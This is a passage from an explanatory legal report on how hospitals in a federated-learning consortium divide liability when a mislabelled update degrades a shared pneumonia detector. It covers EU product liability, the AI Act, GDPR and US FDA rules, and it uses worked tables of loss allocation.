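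ONC's simpler agreement caps liability at $2 million per incident and $5 million per year, whatever the legal basis of the claim, and lists no exception for gross negligence. If a contract with a per-incident cap doesn't define "incident", partners could dispute whether a broken export that spoils 42 updates counts as one incident or 42. A sensible definition treats all updates affected by the same cause as one incident.

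An indemnity is worth little if the hospital cannot pay it. ONC's agreement requires insurance against cyber risks and professional errors, reserves for cyber incidents, or a mixture of both. A policy written for intrusions may not cover a mislabelled export, so partners in a federated network should check theirs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that insurance for harm to others usually weakens the incentive to take care more than insurance for one's own losses does. People insured against their own injuries still want to avoid them. A hospital that uses the shared model on its own patients keeps some of that motivation, and a deductible would add to it.

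The partners also need someone to settle disputes. Kuo and colleagues found that in larger networks, an "inner circle" of experienced organisations makes the decisions. Those organisations may have lost money through the fault, and the coordinator may have contributed to it, so neither should judge the hospital. Both US agreements require members to try a dispute process before going to court, but eHealth Exchange's process is non-binding and ONC's cannot award damages. A consortium could give its expert more power over technical questions. The expert would rerun a test or inspect the export within days, then make a decision on a hold or suspension that binds everyone. Courts could still decide large money claims.

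### Three versions of the label fault

The proposed terms can be applied to the hypothetical loss of 1 million euros, made up of 200,000 for retraining and testing, 300,000 in lost income and 500,000 for a patient's claim. The allocation rules are as follows:

- A partner in breach pays the repair costs. If there is no breach, or if prompt reporting protects the partner at fault, the ten hospitals pay 20,000 euros each.
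- Each hospital bears its own lost income, unless another partner was grossly negligent or caused the harm deliberately.
- A partner in breach covers the patient's claim, up to a separate cap of 1 million euros. Otherwise, the claim stays with the treating hospital and its insurer.
- If several partners are in breach, the expert divides these costs according to their relative fault.

The total loss is the same in each version so the results are comparable, although early reporting would normally reduce the loss. The coordinator is a separate university, and the treating doctor made no mistake of their own.

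In the first version, the tenth hospital tests the upgrade properly but misses the swapped labels. It discovers them after the model's release and reports them within a day. It pays 20,000 euros, and the other nine hospitals bear 980,000. Half of the total is a patient's claim that insurance may cover, so this split may be less harsh than it looks. The nine could also agree to share such claims, which would cost each of the ten hospitals 50,000 euros.

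In the second version, a radiologist notices the wrong labels two days after the upgrade and tells the IT department, which does nothing for six weeks. The hospital has broken its duties to stop and report, so it owes 700,000 euros if the delay caused the loss. If its conduct counts as gross negligence, it also owes the 300,000 in lost income.

Such a large jump can distort the decision. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites research on US states where victims lose all compensation if they are mostly at fault. Juries there were less likely to put a victim's share above 50% than juries in states without that cut-off. An expert might similarly hesitate to find gross negligence. A sliding scale would avoid the jump. If the hospital owed 10% of the others' lost income for each week it knowingly delayed, six weeks would add 180,000 euros.

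In the third version, an intruder swaps the labels. eHealth Exchange holds a member responsible for harm caused by an intruder only to the extent that the member's breach or negligence let the intruder in. The tenth hospital would pay 20,000 euros if it had the agreed security in place and reported the intrusion within a day, but 700,000 euros if it had left a former employee's account open and did not report the intrusion promptly.

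So far, the partners had agreed to test only the merged model, and the merged update of 0.1 passed the coordinator's test. Suppose the agreement also required a test of each hospital's update, and the coordinator skipped it. The expert can run the missing test on the saved update of −8. If the update fails, the omission contributed to the loss. Otherwise, skipping the test made no difference, and the coordinator owes nothing for it.

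The table assumes that the saved update fails. Where the hospital and coordinator are both at fault, the split is 60% to the hospital and 40% to the coordinator, because the hospital in the second version knew about the fault and the coordinator did not. This split is illustrative, and careless security might justify a different one. Amounts are in thousands of euros and assume no gross negligence.

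| Version | Coordinator's tests | Tenth hospital | Coordinator | Nine other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported within a day | all run | 20 | 0 | 980 |
| Reported within a day | one skipped | 0 | 700 | 300 |
| Ignored for six weeks | all run | 700 | 0 | 300 |
| Ignored for six weeks | one skipped | 420 | 280 | 300 |
| Intruder, agreed security | all run | 20 | 0 | 980 |
| Intruder, agreed security | one skipped | 0 | 700 | 300 |
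| Intruder, careless security | all run | 700 | 0 | 300 |
| Intruder, careless security | one skipped | 420 | 280 | 300 |

Dividing liability by relative fault has a parallel in US law. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* describes a 2026 Colorado law that divides liability this way between developers and deployers of automated decision systems, but only in certain discrimination cases.

A university may refuse to coordinate if one skipped test could cost it 700,000 euros. Excusing the university from all liability would remove a reason to run the tests, and the hospitals cannot run them in its place. The partners could instead pay for the university's insurance and give it the same protection as a hospital if it reports a skipped test within 24 hours.

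## Who answers to patients and regulators?

A consortium agreement can divide a loss among the partners, but it cannot take rights away from people who never signed it. The patient whose pneumonia the detector missed can still sue anyone the law makes liable, and a regulator can still act against anyone the law makes responsible. Caps and indemnities matter afterwards, when the party that paid tries to recover money from the others.

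### Proving the patient's case

The obvious defendant is the hospital that sent the patient home, since a hospital is normally legally responsible for its staff's mistakes. In a negligence claim, the patient must prove that the hospital failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. In the example the doctor made no mistake, so the patient would need to prove another failure, such as the hospital using the detector without first testing it on its own patients.

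The patient could also sue the tenth hospital for exporting swapped labels, or the coordinator for skipping a test. These claims are harder to bring because the patient has probably never heard of either party, and the evidence is in those parties' export logs and saved updates. A court may also doubt whether a hospital owes a duty of care to people it never treated.

Figures for the whole model may not be enough to prove causation. With the swapped labels, the detector misses 18 pneumonia patients in 100 instead of 10. If the fault only added misses, it caused 8 of those 18, or 44%. A court that requires causation to be more likely than not would want more specific evidence, such as results from retraining the model repeatedly and testing each version on this patient's own X-ray.

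### Liability without fault in the EU

Patients in the EU will not always have to prove carelessness when a newer model harms them. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products however careful they were, and it treats software as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this date from 9 December, but the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* still gives the old one. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which was not written with software in mind.

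The manufacturer is whoever develops the product, or has someone else develop it and presents it under their own name. The university that coordinates the training is the manufacturer if it releases the detector. If ten hospitals release the detector under a shared name, all ten might be manufacturers. The Directive applies only to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not they are free, so a university that shares a research model with its partners may fall outside it.

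The tenth hospital could be liable as the maker of a defective component, because components include intangible items integrated into a product. It is unclear whether one update among ten is such an item. The update goes into the model, but nobody could sell it or use it alone.

The patient must still prove a defect, an injury and a link between them. A single missed case does not prove a defect, because a detector with 90% sensitivity misses one in ten patients who have the condition even when it works as intended. The patient has a better argument if the instructions state a sensitivity of 90% and tests now show 82%. If the instructions had stated 82%, it would be harder to argue that the public was entitled to expect more.

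According to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*, the injured person still bears the burden of proof, but it is lighter than before. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence once the claim is plausible. It presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses, or if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of injury suffered. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions. The complexity rule may well apply to a model trained over a hundred rounds at ten sites, although 44% may still fall short of "likely".

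The right to claim normally expires ten years after the product's release, or after 25 years if the injury is slow to appear, so the partners need to keep their records for that long.

A directive takes effect for patients through national laws, and some countries are better prepared than others. Germany's Bundestag scheduled its vote on a new product liability law for 8 October 2026, according to *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026). A press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), announced that week that the law had passed, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that it covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. Austria is late. Consultation on its draft ended on 12 November, and the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky,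 2026).

Until Austria passes its law implementing the Directive, a patient there who sues a private company may have to rely on the old rules, which courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can. A patient who sues a public hospital may be able to invoke the Directive itself.

### Who bears the loss in the end?

Manufacturers cannot use a contract to exclude or limit this liability towards the patient. If several parties are liable for the same injury, each owes the patient the full amount. The patient can therefore collect all 500,000 euros from the coordinator, which must then recover the tenth hospital's share.

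Many US states instead limit some or all defendants to their own share of the damages, while others let the patient collect everything from one defendant. The difference matters when a defendant cannot pay. Suppose the tenth hospital bears 60% of the responsibility and the coordinator 40%, but the hospital can pay only 100,000 euros. The table shows each party's final loss in thousands of euros.

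| Rule | Tenth hospital | Coordinator | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each defendant owes the full amount | 100 | 400 | 0 |
| Each defendant owes only its share | 100 | 200 | 200 |

The consortium agreement can change the first row, but not the patient's figure of zero. If a DESCA cap of 150,000 euros applied to the coordinator's claim, the coordinator would bear at least 350,000 euros even if the tenth hospital could pay the full claim.

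### The provider under the AI Act

Regulators deal mainly with the provider. Under the EU's AI Act, this is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and releases it under their own name or trademark. Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements. An AI system that is a medical device is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it normally does for software that helps make a diagnosis.

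Woisetschläger, Mertel and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning and AI Regulation in the European Union*, argue for reading the EU AI Act's definition of "provider" narrowly, so that it covers only the server operator. They accept that the definition could also cover the clients, which control the data. They favour the narrow reading because the Act has no "joint providership" and regulates the design of a whole system, whereas data protection law can assign separate phases of processing to different parties.

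Woisetschläger and colleagues cite the Commission's 2021 proposal, and the final text supports them only in part. In the version set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider is whoever releases the system under their own name. A university that runs the server is therefore the provider if it releases the detector under its own name, but a contractor that runs the server for a fee is not if the hospitals release the detector under theirs. Releasing a system includes putting it into service for one's own use, so ten hospitals that each adopt the detector under their own name might each be a provider.

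Woisetschläger and colleagues' practical argument is stronger. Treating the coordinator as the single provider gives regulators someone to contact, and only the coordinator can test every merged model. They acknowledge that the coordinator would then be responsible for data it cannot inspect. They suggest binding terms that oblige clients to report on their data, and they see more room for shared responsibility when the clients are hospitals than when they are phones.

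A consortium should choose its provider before the first release and put that party's name on the detector. A clause naming the university as provider will not help if the hospitals release the model under their own names.

### Written terms with the hospitals

The final Act partly closes the gap between responsibility and control. The current text of *Article 25* on the AI Act Service Desk requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act.

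A hospital that sends updates probably counts as such a supplier. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88* reproduces the Act's explanatory text, which includes suppliers that help train and retrain a model. The Act exempts tools that suppliers offer to the public under a free and open-source licence, but hospitals do not publish their updates. For the ten hospitals, the agreement could cover label checks, notice of software changes and access to an auditor after a failed test.

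Since the 2026 amendments, breaches of this duty can lead to fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. The new wording refers to "providers and operators". *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), by the regulation think tank CERRE, distinguishes operators from the suppliers of their inputs. A hospital that only sends updates might therefore escape the fine, but one that also uses the detector is an operator. Member states decide how far authorities can fine public bodies, which include many hospitals.

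A hospital that trains the released detector further on its own patients' data can also unintentionally become the provider of that version. This happens if the original assessment did not foresee the change and the change affects compliance with the Act. The university must then help the hospital, including by telling it about known failure modes. These would surely include the swapped labels once the partners have discovered them.

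A similar question arises when hospitals jointly adapt a large language model. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that anyone who substantially modifies a general-purpose model should count both as a new provider under the AI Act and as a manufacturer under the product liability rules. They recommend keeping the original model for comparison. If the original handles a case correctly and the adapted model does not, the hospitals' training is the more likely cause of the error.

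### Poisoned data and wrong labels

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data and model poisoning. The Act does not prescribe a method, so a provider may use a trimmed mean, an anomaly score or a test of each update. A provider that used plain averaging and tested only the final model would need a good explanation, perhaps that all ten hospitals were well known and well secured.

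The Act uses "model poisoning" to mean attacks on pre-trained components used in training, which is narrower than how federated learning researchers use the term. An update is not obviously a pre-trained component, but this may matter little because the Act also lists "model flaws" as a threat. Another part of the article concerns attacks by unauthorised third parties, a description that fits an intruder better than a dishonest partner with permission to send updates.

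Article 10, on data, fits the software upgrade better than any of this, since the upgrade was not an attack. It requires suitable practices for labelling and cleaning data, and training data that are "to the best extent possible, free of errors". The hospitals can meet some of the requirements jointly. The children's hospital's data, for example, can help make the combined dataset representative even if no other hospital treats children. But the hospitals cannot make up for wrong labels at one of them with correct labels at the other nine.

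Article 9 comes close to requiring a validation gate. The provider must test the system before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance, and must consider whether the system is likely to harm children. A test that reported only overall sensitivity would be a poor way to assess that risk. These duties also apply to a provider that uses secure aggregation, even though it cannot read the individual updates.

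If the provider has reason to think a released system breaks the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system. The provider must also tell the hospitals that use it and, if the system presents a risk to health or safety, investigate the cause and inform the authorities. The provider cannot wait for the partners to decide who was at fault, and DESCA's 30-day remedy period for a partner in breach does not extend the deadline. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years after release.

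### When the duties begin

Most of these duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by a year, to 2 August 2028. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately in Annex III, they start on 2 December 2027. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which give providers a recognised way to show compliance. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that only the standard on quality management was ready by then.

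The rules for devices could change again. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that assess medical devices, explains that the Act's requirements still apply directly to devices. But Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, reports that the Commission proposed in December 2025 to make device law the main framework instead. Device law already requires manufacturers to monitor their products and report serious incidents, so a faulty detector would be regulated even before 2028.

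A detector released before the start date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A consortium that releases a detector in 2027 and retrains it in 2029 must therefore decide whether the retraining counts as a significant design change. Retraining to add a new diagnosis probably would be one, but retraining to replace one hospital's mislabelled data might not be.

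### Research models and clinical models

The AI Act does not apply to systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Ten hospitals that train a detector on stored X-rays and publish the results are therefore outside the Act, even if one of them trains on swapped labels.

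The exemption ends when doctors start using the detector to care for patients, even if the hospitals still call the project research. Silent testing, in which the detector reads new X-rays but doctors do not see the results, is harder to classify because it takes place in a working hospital but does not affect any patient's treatment. The Commission plans several sets of guidelines on the Act, and *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reports that stakeholders have asked for clarity on the research exemptions.

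A project can also move the same model from research to clinical use. The training rounds were exempt when they took place, but at release the provider must show that the training data met the Act's standards. If the hospitals kept no label counts or records of updates during the research phase, they may have to repeat the training.

A research model can still harm a patient if a doctor acts on its output. The patient's negligence claim does not depend on whether the AI Act applies, and using the model outside its approved purpose would probably strengthen that claim.

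### Data protection after a faulty update

A faulty update can also create duties under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). If an intruder swapped the labels, the tenth hospital has probably had a personal data breach, because the GDPR's definition of a breach includes unlawfully altering data. The controller, whoever decides why and how to process the data, must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put patients at risk.

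*The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning* (Jacquemin, 2026) explains that hospitals, the consortium and the coordinator can all be joint controllers, depending on who makes the decisions. The technical design alone does not determine this. The paper also cites a review that found that updates often remain personal data, so the GDPR can limit who opens saved updates and how long the partners keep them.

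The coordinator's efforts to prevent faults can change its legal role. Woisetschläger and colleagues warn that if it sets far-reaching rules for how clients handle their data, it may become the controller and the clients processors acting on its instructions. Requiring clients to check ten labels after each software change seems unlikely to have that effect, but controlling in detail which records each hospital uses might.

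### The United States

A patient in the United States would normally sue under state law, for negligence, product liability or both. In the 2026 law review article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues, with qualifications, that negligence should be the main basis of liability for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Ramakrishnan sees limits to product liability when a developer uses a model internally or gives only private access to it. Both conditions apply to a detector that hospitals train for their own use. US courts also usually treat hospitals as service providers rather than product sellers.

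Carelessness is hard to prove in a negligence claim. Ramakrishnan proposes that a patient should be able to reach a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance. This would help if the detector called every X-ray healthy, but it would help less if the detector missed one case, because a sound detector could do the same.

Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and calls for regulation before release. The same problem affects the consortium's protection for prompt reporting. If the tenth hospital reports the swapped labels within a day, it may owe its partners only 20,000 euros, but the patient's lawyer could use the report as evidence against the hospital. Ramakrishnan describes the first major group of tort suits over foundation models, which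 includes claims over suicides that chatbots allegedly induced. Such cases offer little guidance on dividing responsibility among ten hospitals.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that analyses medical images for diagnosis as a medical device. The manufacturer normally needs FDA authorisation before releasing the software, and again before making any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Repeated applications would be slow for a model that hospitals retrain often, so federal law has allowed predetermined change control plans since 2022. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

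A consortium could include its validation gate in such a plan. For example, the plan might allow retraining on new X-rays from the same ten hospitals if the new model still passes the partners' release test for sensitivity. A retrained model that failed this test would need a new application or more work. The same might be true of a model trained after the partners had expelled a hospital, if the plan had specified the data sources.

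The manufacturer remains responsible for the detector after it passes the agreed test. If the manufacturer learns that the detector may have contributed to a death or serious injury, it must normally report this to the FDA within 30 days. Hospitals have their own reporting duties, with a deadline of ten working days. Patients can usually still sue over a device that the FDA has authorised. Federal law blocks many state claims over devices that went through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review, but far fewer over those that took the more common route of showing similarity to an existing device.

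Partners can train a model on stored X-rays without FDA authorisation to market it as a device. If hospitals test an unauthorised detector on patients, the FDA's rules for investigational devices can apply, including review by an ethics board and, for riskier studies, the FDA's advance permission. As in the EU, the partners need to know which version of the model each hospital is using and for what purpose, because a research version used on patients by mistake may not have passed any of these reviews.
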